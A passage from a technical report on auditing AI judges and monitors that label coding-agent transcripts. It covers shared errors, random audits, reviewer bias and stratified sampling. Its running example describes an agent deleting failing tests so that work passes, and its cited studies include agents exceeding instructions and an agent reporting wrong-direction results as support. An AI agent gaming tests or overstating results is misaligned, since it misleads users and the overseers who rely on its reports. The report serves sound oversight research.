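| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, average-based probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and chance alone would produce the rest. A modest drop in correlation therefore reduces shared errors by about one percentage point. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

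Choosing the least correlated pair of judges could be harmful. On simple facts, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its members were less accurate. A developer can't infer how many errors two judges share from who made the judges. The developer has to measure this, which requires labels.

### Ranking the claims that both models accept

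The consistency floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but doesn't distinguish the consistent ones from correct agreements. To find these errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of shared errors. It uses the internal activity of both models to rank the claims that both probes accept by how likely they are to be false.

AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen shared error ranks above a randomly chosen correct agreement. With average-based probes, the detector reached 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it had learned from. On a dataset it had not seen, it scored 0.64 with average-based probes and 0.66 with logistic ones. The researchers also counted how many shared errors a reviewer would find by checking the top 10% of the ranking, using average-based probes:

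| Where the detector learned | Errors among its top 10% | Errors in a random review |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 31–48% | 5–18% |
| Other datasets | 17–61% | 10–36% |

The ranges cover different datasets. On the popular misconceptions, a detector trained on other data found errors in 40% of the claims it ranked as most suspect, only slightly more than the 36% found in a random review. In 67 of 428 tests on unfamiliar data, its ranking was worse than chance, so reviewers would have found more errors by starting with the claims it ranked lowest.

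A detector that used only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that used both. Logistic probes trained to tell true claims from false did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. The shared errors of weak judges seem to have no special signature, and a more accurate detector finds them because it is right more often.

Another ranking, which takes fewer resources, uses the probes' confidence. It puts first the claims on which the less certain probe was closest to undecided. Its AUROC was 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with average-based ones, and it beat detectors trained on other datasets. In the top 10% of this ranking, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random review. Because this is a form of low-confidence review, it tends to miss the errors that both probes make confidently.

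All of these rankings depend on probes that learned from labelled claims. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without any. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that a claim is true and p⁻ its probability that the negation is true, the two should add up to one, so the training penalises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A second penalty discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features, not only truth, can satisfy the consistency condition, and found that the method often picked up whichever feature was most prominent. Gorbett and colleagues found an extreme case in which the two versions of a claim in their prompts differed only in ending with "Yes" or "No", and a probe could satisfy both penalties using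 only that last word.

Labelled data does not guarantee a reliable probe either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested common probing methods on 16 models and found that none gave a reliable signal of truth that carried over to new settings. Some did worse than simply asking the model. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, so they can't be used on most commercial judges.

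### Evidence that the judges did not have

Another way to find shared errors is to check the panel's labels against information the panel did not have. The four models in Gun's study read only selected passages, a median of 12% of each document. Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of 420 reports in full. The original four had all found no loan limit in 220 of these reports, but the new models found one in 16 of the 220. After weighting the sample to represent all the reports, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong.

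All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which kinds of clause the prompt asked for. None of the misses was a clause that the models had been asked to find but overlooked. The new readers were also language models, so the 5% would not include any mistakes they shared with the original four.

For an agent's transcripts, the missing evidence might be what the user did next. In the Excel macro case, only the user's annoyed reply exposed the mistake, and a judge that read the reply would have been much more likely to catch it. The company in the invented example could send reviewers the transcripts where the judges agreed but the user then complained or undid the agent's work. This assumes that users notice the errors, and someone who wanted a release that evening may not discover for weeks that the agent deleted the failing tests.

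A consistency check would probably not help with those 120 transcripts. A judge that takes the instruction literally will accept "the agent did what the user wanted" and reject "the agent did not do what the user wanted". Its answer flips as it should, so the check finds no inconsistency. The complement also needs careful wording, because "the agent did what the user asked" and "the agent did something the user would object to" can both be true, and a judge that accepts both may be right.

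The company could instead adapt Gun's experiment by changing a rule that all the judges share. It might add to the rubric that the purpose of an instruction counts as well as its wording, run the panel again and review the transcripts on which the unanimous label changed. This could expose many of the 120 errors without any human labels, but someone would first have to suspect that wording and purpose were the problem.

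Training a detector requires less insight but many more labels. Gorbett and colleagues evaluated theirs only where they had at least 20 shared errors. At the 2% error rate of the agreed transcripts, reviewers choosing at random would have to check about 1,000 of them to find 20 shared errors, twice the company's whole budget.

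## Random audits of the cases judges agree on

The other rules select cases where the judges' output suggests an error, for example through a split vote or low confidence. A random audit can also find errors that the output gives no sign of. If the company picks 500 of the 8,500 agreed transcripts at random, each has a 1 in 17 chance of reaching a reviewer, including those that every judge mislabelled with full confidence. On average, the sample will therefore contain a seventeenth of the shared errors, regardless of what caused them or which transcripts they are in.

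This holds only if the sample is random. Taking the 500 most recent transcripts, or the 500 shortest, assumes that they resemble the rest. Dropping the transcripts that reviewers can't decide on similarly assumes that they resemble the ones reviewers could decide. If reviewers find ten errors in 500 cases and can't decide on another 20, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 6%.

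### The chance of seeing an error

Suppose that a share p of the labels is wrong. One random review turns up a correct label with probability 1 − p, and n reviews all turn up correct labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2%, 100 reviews find at least one error 87% of the time. (The formula treats the draws as independent. Reviewers who never draw the same case twice do slightly better.)

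The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when reviewers find no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Under this "rule of three", if n random reviews find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one audit in 20 would find no errors. After 500 reviews with no errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 50 wrong labels among the company's 8,500 agreed transcripts.

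| True error rate | Reviews for a 50% chance of seeing an error | Reviews for a 95% chance | Chance of seeing one in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 5% |

Random audits can reveal a bad panel after a few reviews, but they need many more to show that a panel is excellent. If 9.1% of unanimous labels were wrong, as in Kohli's panel, 32 reviews would give a 95% chance of finding an error. The last row of the table assumes a stream of cases much larger than the audit. Among 10,000 transcripts, an error rate of 0.01% means one wrong label, and the company would have to read 9,500 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it.

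Severe errors are often rare, and a random audit is no more likely to pick a given severe case than a trivial one. If the monitor in OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks had missed 20 severe cases, a random audit of 500 tasks would have had only about a 17% chance of including any of them.

Estimates of total harm are even less reliable. Suppose that one of the company's 620 wrong labels is on a transcript where the AI labeller missed the deletion of a customer database, which costs a thousand times as much as any of the other errors. That case accounts for 62% of the total cost. Nineteen out of 20 audits of 500 transcripts would miss it, and the company would typically estimate its losses at less than half the true figure. In the remaining audit, the company would include the case, scale its cost up twentyfold and get an estimate about 13 times too high. A company that worries about such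 cases has to give them a higher chance of review than the others.

### Five hundred reviews in the example

A random sample of 500 of the 10,000 transcripts contains about 31 wrong labels, eight or nine of which are shared errors. The proportion of wrong labels in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the panel's error rate, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. An estimate from the split cases alone is too low, even if people review all of them.

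If the company draws all 500 from the agreed transcripts, it can expect to find about ten wrong labels, all of them shared errors. About seven would come from the scenario in which instruction and purpose diverge, where reviewing low-confidence cases finds none. But about 490 of the 500 reviews would only confirm a correct label.

Ten errors also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to between 80 and 310 wrong labels in the agreed transcripts.

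### Errors by the reviewers

Reviewers' own mistakes make the errors that judges share look more common than they are. If reviewers mislabel 3% of transcripts, whichever label is correct, they will overturn nearly all of the ten wrong labels in the sample, but also about 15 of the 490 correct ones. About three in five of their roughly 25 changes would then be mistakes.

If a is the share of labels that reviewers overturn and e is their own error rate, then

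a = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a at 4.9% and e at 3%, the formula gives the true rate of 2%. If the company instead assumed a reviewer error rate of 2%, it would calculate 3.0%, and if it assumed 4%, it would calculate 1.0%. When errors are this rare, the company needs to know its reviewers' error rate quite precisely to estimate the panel's.

Second readings remove most of the false alarms, provided reviewers make their mistakes on different cases. Suppose a second reviewer reads every transcript whose label the first one overturned, and a third settles any disagreement. A budget of 500 readings then covers about 460 transcripts, with 23 second readings and 13 third readings. The company ends up with about nine real errors and one false alarm, instead of ten real errors and 15 false alarms.

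This cheap version has the flaw of discrepant analysis, because the second reviewer sees only overturned labels. The second reviewer can remove an error from the company's list but can't add one that the first reviewer missed. This hardly matters when reviewers miss only 3% of wrong labels, but some miss far more. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, compared routine annotation in batches of over 10,000 texts with a later, more careful round. The routine annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for many labels they missed about half of the texts that deserved it. The comparison used texts that had produced disagreement, which probably makes the annotators look worse than they were.

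If reviewers recognise only a share s of the wrong labels and raise no false alarms, the chance of finding at least one error falls to 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ and the rule of three becomes 3/(sn). When s is 0.5, an audit of 500 cases that finds no errors gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate instead of 0.6%. Second reviewers should therefore also read some of the labels that the first reviewer upheld. If the company mixes these with overturned labels, the second reviewer can't tell what the first decided.

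Human reviewers can agree and still be wrong, just as judges can. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored whether pairs of records described the same thing, and their scores correlated almost perfectly (0.985). When the researchers compared the average scores with the known answers, they found that the two people had recognised every true match but failed to reject 17% of the false ones.

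### Whether people repeat the models' mistakes

A human audit can catch an error the AI judges share only if the reviewers don't make it too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and model answers to 3,957 questions, some of which involved spotting deceptive models and unsafe plans by agents. The most common answer among three paid raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People therefore added more to either model than the other model did.

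Still, on the questions Sonnet got wrong, the human raters were right only 36.7% of the time. Reviewers who did no better on the company's transcripts would recognise fewer than four of the ten shared errors in its sample. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models found difficult, and the raters were not specialists.

Studies in other fields also suggest that people share fewer errors with models than models share with each other, but still share some. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 medical case descriptions, in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors did from each other. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to be wrong in the same direction,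 and that this tendency was strong on one benchmark. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

Even reviewers whose errors are unrelated to the judges' may not help much. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated copies. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. People's errors were largely unrelated to the models', but people judged that generator's images correctly only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A reviewer who guessed on the company's sample would overturn five of the ten wrong labels and 245 of the 490 correct ones.

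### Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first

Showing reviewers the AI's answer can make them more likely to choose it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. Groups of five assigned themes to excerpts from community discussions, either on their own or after seeing a language model's suggestions. For discussions about health and vaccination, the human majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when annotators hadn't seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions didn't make the annotators any faster, although companies may be tempted to show them because approving a label seems quicker than producing one.

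The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 labels against each set of human labels. The F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed labels, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The choice of themes is subjective, so neither set is simply correct, but an audit that shows people the judge's suggestions would greatly overstate how much people independently agree with it.

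The effect also appears when there is a right answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual sentences on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Where the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did significantly worse than people without help. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not reduce accuracy where it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience, and by then showing them everything made them less accurate than giving them no help.

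Shi and colleagues tried to weaken the influence of the AI's first choice by showing raters three possible answers in random order, without the AI's confidence in them. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw these answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.7% with the answers and 62.5% without, because raters who saw them did better where Sonnet was right. A company that tracked only its reviewers' average accuracy would not notice that they were catching fewer of the judge's mistakes. The study was not a controlled test of assistance, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

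The evidence favours giving reviewers the transcript and any relevant records, but not the panel's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* describes a compromise in which annotators see the model's answer only after recording their own. A company that did this could estimate the panel's error rate from reviewers' first answers, then let them reconsider those answers after seeing the verdict when correcting individual labels.

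### Blind review and adjudication

In a blind review, the reviewer sees the case and the rubric but not the judge's verdict or anything that might reveal it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, checked AI judges that looked for coding agents exceeding their instructions. The human annotator read 30 transcripts without knowing the verdict or which model was the agent. For one of the judges, Lim and Neo also hid whether the agent had received an explicit rule against what it did. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a blind check of 100 outputs that also hid the judge's reasons and the method that produced each output. People agreed with the judge on 91% of them, but the researchers had picked equal numbers of passes and failures, so the judge's accuracy on an ordinary mix may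 differ.

Lim and Neo's annotator could not decide two of the 30 cases, and agreed with the judges on 25 of the other 28. In all three disagreements, the agent had changed a file when the user had only asked a question. The annotator ignored the changes because they affected only comments or documentation, but the rubric counted any edit, so the researchers ruled that the annotator was wrong. A second annotator with the same idea of what matters might have made the same three mistakes. But the annotator may have been right about what users mind, and the rubric too strict. An audit can raise such a question, but someone then has to decide what the label should mean.

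When reviewers disagree, the simplest way to settle the final label is a majority vote. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research ethics, three people labelled 997 responses and agreed unanimously on 88.3%. The two AI judges matched the human majority on about 91% of the responses they judged. This approach needs three people to read every case. Having two people read each case and an adjudicator settle only the disputed ones takes fewer readings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had two annotators decide test cases under written rules, and they agreed on 80% of the decisions. A third person settled the rest using the annotators' sheets and the source documents, without seeing the answer key. That person had also led the work that produced the first draft of the labels, so the check was less independent than it could have been.

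Using a language model as the second reader saves more human time, but can reintroduce the shared errors. Li and colleagues used a language model for the second opinion when they examined the apparent errors of JEV and GPT-6, and a human adjudicator reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the human annotator. They warn that this model may fail in the same ways as the judges. Mistakes that both the annotator and the model missed never reached the adjudicator. The study also included a control sample of cases that both judges had apparently got right, so that people could look for errors that neither the judges nor the benchmark's labels had revealed.

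*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) took a much less independent approach. Two people re-examined only the cases where two language models and the existing label did not all agree, and they could see that label and both models' reasons. If they could not reach a consensus, the final label was the majority of five votes: theirs, the two models' and the existing label. With two possible labels, the votes of two people who disagree cancel out, so the models and the existing label decide the result. If the two models agreed, they would outvote the existing label in the cases that people found hardest to settle.

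### From one error to its pattern

Understanding why the judges mislabelled one transcript can help reviewers find the other 119 like it, while correcting the label fixes only that transcript. But a reviewer who sees only one transcript with deleted tests may assume that an odd request confused the judges.

Suppose reviewers need to see three examples before they recognise a pattern. A random audit of 100 agreed transcripts has a 76% chance of including at least one of the 120 errors from the scenario in which instruction and purpose diverge, but only a 17% chance of including at least three. With 500 reviews, the chance of including at least three is 97%. If a rare type of error occurs at rate p, reviewers need to check about 6.3/p transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples, roughly twice as many as they need to see one.

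The examples may also go to different reviewers, who may explain them differently. The annotators in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* agreed on 80% of decisions, but named exactly the same set of deciding clauses in only 15% of cases. Reviewers should therefore record both the correct label and what they think went wrong, and one person should read all the explanations.

Collecting a judge's errors can make a pattern easy to see. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) had two people check 60 verdicts by a judge that marked answers as right or wrong. The judge had made ten mistakes, and each time it had rejected a correct answer that used different wording, another name or another unit. A developer could add a rule about equivalent answers to the judge's instructions.

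Other patterns appear only when someone compares rates across groups of cases. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test that uses riddles from many cultures, found that its two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. One cause, similar to Kim's, was that each judge rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Comparing rates across models also showed that the judges were too lenient towards the strongest ones. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

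Finding one error is sometimes enough to improve later checks, if the reviewer can trace its cause. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tested a hypothesis about brain connections in people with schizophrenia. The agent counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the difference ran in the wrong direction. Automated review missed the mistake, but a person found it by inspecting the code and the results. Almost all of the 24 comparisons had seemed to support the hypothesis, but only 12 did after the correction. The team then added a permanent check that a result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

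The company could likewise flag every transcript in which an agent deletes or weakens a test. That rule would find many of the remaining errors of this kind, but not those where the same misreading takes another form. For example, an agent asked to clear a backlog of complaints might close them all unread, and a search for deleted tests would miss that transcript.

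## Stratifying review by scenario type

If the company suspects that its judges misread a whole kind of request, it can reserve some of its reviews for that kind. A random sample of 500 from all 10,000 transcripts would include only about 30 of the 600 in which the judges agreed and instruction and purpose diverge. With stratified sampling, the company assigns each transcript to one stratum and chooses how many to draw at random from each.

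Ten reviews in this high-error scenario have an 89% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 18% for ten reviews drawn from all the agreed transcripts. Thirty reviews have a 96% chance of finding three or more, which may be enough for reviewers to recognise the pattern. A random audit of the agreed transcripts would need about 450 reviews to do as well.

### Three ways to divide the budget

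Suppose there are H strata, that stratum h holds N_h of the N cases, and that a share p_h of its labels is wrong. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the n reviews as it has of the cases:

n_h = n × N_h / N

Equal allocation gives every stratum n/H reviews, whatever its size. Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, uses both size and error rate:

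n_h ∝ N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

The square root is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 if a label is wrong and 0 if it is right. It is zero when all the labels in a stratum are right or all are wrong, and highest, at 0.5, when half are wrong. Samples from a mixed stratum vary more by chance, so estimating that stratum's error rate to the same precision takes more reviews. For a fixed number of reviews, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate.

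The company could use three strata: the split cases, the 600 agreed cases of the troubled scenario, and all other agreed cases. Multiplying each stratum's size by its standard deviation gives 1,500 × 0.458 = 687 for the first, 600 × 0.4 = 240 for the second and 7,900 × 0.079 = 627 for the third. The total is 1,554, so the split cases get 687/1,554 of the 500 reviews, or 221.

| | Cases | Share wrong | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
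|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges split | 1,500 | 30% | 75 | 167 | 221 |
| Judges agree; instruction and purpose diverge | 600 | 20% | 30 | 167 | 77 |
| Judges agree, all other cases | 7,900 | 0.6% | 395 | 166 | 202 |
| Wrong labels found | | | 31 | 84 | 83 |
| Shared errors among them | | | 8 or 9 | 34 | 17 |
| Margin of error, percentage points | | | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Under Neyman allocation, 83 of the 500 reviewed labels (16.6%) are wrong, because the sample over-represents error-prone scenario types. To estimate the panel's overall error rate, the company has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of all transcripts, which gives 6.2%. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,200 reviews to match the precision of these 500.

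Equal allocation is almost as precise as Neyman allocation here and finds twice as many shared errors. Neyman allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall rate. A company that wanted only to find shared errors, and already knew about the troubled scenario, could review 500 of that scenario's 600 transcripts and find 100 of the 120 wrong labels, but it would learn nothing about the other 9,400 transcripts.

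Equal allocation makes most sense when the goal is to estimate the error rate in every stratum. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a check of AI judges in which experts' reviews were spread about equally across the judge's output levels. The experts' sheets did not show the judge's label. The paper warns that the resulting statistics describe the judges' reliability on this sample, not their average agreement with experts over ordinary output.

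When strata differ greatly in size, equal allocation can be worse than not stratifying. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. Most answers had high confidence, so equal allocation put most of the reviews into groups that held few of the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the confidence boundaries so that each stratum holds about the same number of cases, which makes proportional and equal allocation nearly identical.

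### Estimating the error rates first

The company can't calculate 221, 77 and 202 at the outset, because the formula uses the error rates that the reviews are supposed to reveal. It needs a pilot. In the two-stage method of *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, people first check ten cases from each stratum. If x of the m pilot labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is

(x + ½) / (m + 1)

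and the remaining reviews follow Neyman allocation with these estimates. The added half prevents a stratum from looking perfect. Ten reviews of the company's 7,900 other agreed transcripts would find no errors 94% of the time. Without the adjustment, the formula would then send no more reviewers there, although 50 of those labels are wrong.

The adjustment turns zero errors in ten into an estimate of 4.5%, about seven times the true rate, so the company reviews that stratum too heavily. If the pilot finds three, two and no errors in the three strata, the final allocation is 136, 55 and 309 reviews, which find about 54 wrong labels instead of 83. The pilot also has an 11% chance of finding no errors in the troubled scenario, which would leave about 33 reviews there, close to the proportional number.

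Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones tends to make the estimated error rate too low. If a stratum's pilot happens to contain no errors, the stratum receives few further reviews, so the pilot result keeps its weight in the average. A pilot that happens to contain unusually many errors leads to many further reviews, which dilute its result. The two-stage method avoids this bias by counting the pilot cases as known and using only the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum.

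This correction can add more error than it removes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, simulated audits of 19 question-answering systems, with 250 human labels for each system's 1,000 answers. Simple averaging biased some estimates by as much as 1.83 percentage points, but it had a lower total error than one-stage proportional sampling for 14 systems. The unbiased method did not beat proportional sampling for any system. The researchers also warn against making too many strata. On one dataset, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 of them with only two labels each, and halving the number of score bands gave better estimates.

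### How many reviews stratification saves

Prediction-powered inference is a way to estimate an average from many AI labels and a few human ones. It takes the average AI score over all cases and adds the average difference between human and AI scores on the cases that people reviewed. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, introduced a version that makes this correction separately in each stratum. If f is the judge's score, y the human label and w_h the stratum's share of all cases, the estimate is

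Σ w_h × [λ_h × mean(f over all cases in h) + mean(y − λ_h f over reviewed cases in h)]

The weight λ_h controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. It can be close to 1 where the judge predicts human labels well and close to 0 where it doesn't. The best allocation is again Neyman's, but it uses the standard deviation of y − λ_h f, the part of the human label that the judge fails to predict. This standard deviation isn't known in advance, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. The resulting confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the judge is badly calibrated, but they may be wider than necessary.

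One test of the method used summaries that people had marked as supported or unsupported by the source document, divided into ten strata by the judge's score. With 300 human ratings, the method's estimate was about as precise as one from 600 human ratings alone. Stratifying brought no gain in a simulation where the judge was equally biased and equally noisy in both strata.

In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) study essays and other texts that a language model scores, some of which people recheck. They show that, under proportional allocation, the gain from stratifying depends on how much the model's average error differs between strata. A good stratum therefore groups texts on which the model makes errors of the same size and direction, even if the texts differ in quality. If an AI judge is too lenient about coding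 tasks and too strict about customer service, the two belong in separate strata, even if users are satisfied equally often with both.

The number of human reviews a study needs depends partly on how they are divided among strata. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim (2026) calculated this number for a judge that is more reliable in one stratum than in another. In her worked example, the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum of 500 cases and 30% in another. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 reviews in the first stratum and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. With a poor division, 150 in the first and 45 in the second, the same precision takes 195 reviews.

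Kim then compared the best division with uniform allocation, which here means reviewing the same share of every stratum. The best division saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the judge explained 80% of the variation in one stratum and 10% in the other. When those figures were 60% and 30%, it saved barely 2%. Neyman allocation saves much more in the invented example, where it needs only about half as many reviews as proportional allocation for the same precision, because the error rates differ sharply between strata. Kim also warns that overestimating the judge's reliability in a pilot leads to too few human reviews.

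Allocating reviews by the judge's confidence, without a pilot, is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that it lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems compared with proportional allocation. The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave the answers in its highest-scoring stratum a probability close to 1 of being good, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 reviews to five, but people approved only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme improved the results in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme worsened the results in 26.

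A simple safeguard is to add a constant to the estimated standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer each test question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning. If p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the number of reviews is proportional to

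N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

The square root never exceeds 0.5, so a question in the least certain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be reviewed as one in the most certain stratum. Even with this limit, the rule saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with simple random sampling.

Stratifying by confidence would help the company less than stratifying by scenario. Suppose its strata were the split cases, the 1,000 agreed cases with low confidence and the 7,500 agreed cases with high confidence. Even if the company knew the true error rates and used Neyman allocation, it would find only about seven shared errors, four of them from the troubled scenario, because that scenario's wrong labels would be scattered among all the high-confidence ones.

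### Types that can expose a wrong reading

Sorting transcripts by subject or programming language may not help either. To find out whether the judges misread users' goals, the company needs to separate cases where two readings of a goal lead to different recommended actions from cases where both lead to the same one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this distinction for agents that learn a proxy, a goal similar but not identical to the intended one. The paper classifies the levels, or versions of the environment, in which an agent trains. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there cannot penalize an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy at the expense of the intended goal.

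If a user asks an agent to change the date format throughout a file, a judge that considers only the wording of the request will normally give the same label as one that also considers its purpose. Reviewers could confirm every label on a thousand such transcripts without learning which reading the judges use. If the user asks the agent to get rid of test failures, the two readings can lead to different actions, and a single review may be enough to show the difference.

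Even then, the misreading shows up in a transcript only if the agent did something that is acceptable under one reading but not the other. When the agent repairs the faulty program, the failures disappear and the purpose is met, so its behaviour is acceptable under both. The company could therefore divide the 600 transcripts again, by whether the agent took the shortcut. Wrong labels should be much more common in the transcripts where it did.

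Someone can find such types by writing down two plausible readings of a request and asking what an agent would do under each. Comparing agents can also help. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave five OpenAI models the same scenarios. All five broke OpenAI's Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement. In many of these scenarios, principles in the Spec conflicted. The company could run several agents on a sample of requests and look for types where they act differently. This may reveal a second reading even when the judges approve everything, but it fails if all the agents take the same shortcut.

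### Who defines and assigns the types

The easiest way to sort 10,000 transcripts is to have a language model propose the types and assign each transcript to one. But if the model misinterprets transcripts in the same way as the judges, it may omit the type that matters. For example, if it wrongly infers that the user wanted the tests deleted, it would classify the transcript as routine maintenance instead of as a case where the instruction and its purpose differ.

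In an extreme case, the company tells the model to create a separate stratum for transcripts in which instruction and purpose diverge, but the model detects the divergence only in the 480 transcripts that the panel labelled correctly. It puts the 120 that the panel mislabelled with the remaining agreed cases. Reviewers could then check all 480 and find no errors, and the company would wrongly conclude that its judges make no errors in this scenario. Neyman allocation would give the stratum almost no reviews, and reviewers would find about seven shared errors overall instead of 17.

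The estimate of the panel's overall error rate would still be unbiased. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove this for any division into strata and any fixed allocation, provided that reviewers check at least one random case from each stratum and weight the results by stratum size. But bad strata make the estimate less precise and errors harder to find. They also make statements about a particular type misleading, because the type no longer contains the cases its name suggests.

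Models also leave out types for reasons unrelated to the judges. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether models could organise research papers into categories as experts do. An analysis of 1,000 model-written taxonomies found failures such as missing core subfields that experts recognised and using inconsistent criteria for categories at the same level.

People who know the work can name types of case that a model would miss, but only those they have thought of. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a study of replies that AI drafts for doctors, combined human and model suggestions. Physicians and researchers first listed common errors. OpenAI's o3-mini then went through 1,000 messages and proposed a new category whenever none of the existing ones fitted, and people refined the list by coding 100 messages by hand. The model could add only errors it noticed.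 Physicians later reviewed 100 messages, half from those in which the AI had found an error and half from those in which it had found none, so they could also catch errors it had missed.

Whoever defines the types, the company can make assigning them less circular by using recorded facts, such as whether the number of tests fell or the agent edited a safeguard. If a type depends on judgement, a person or model can assign it from the user's request alone, before seeing what the agent did, so the assignment can't depend on whether the agent's shortcut looks acceptable. A model may still overlook ambiguity in the request, so people should check some of its assignments.

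### Searching clusters for confident errors

Clustering software can group similar cases without anyone naming the types first. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used such groups to search for errors that a model makes with high confidence. In their main example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats learns to rely on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

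Their method considers only the cases that the classifier has confidently given one chosen label, such as "cat". It first divides them into partitions with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. A person then checks one random case from every partition. After that, the search repeatedly chooses the partition i with the highest value of

ū_i + b_i

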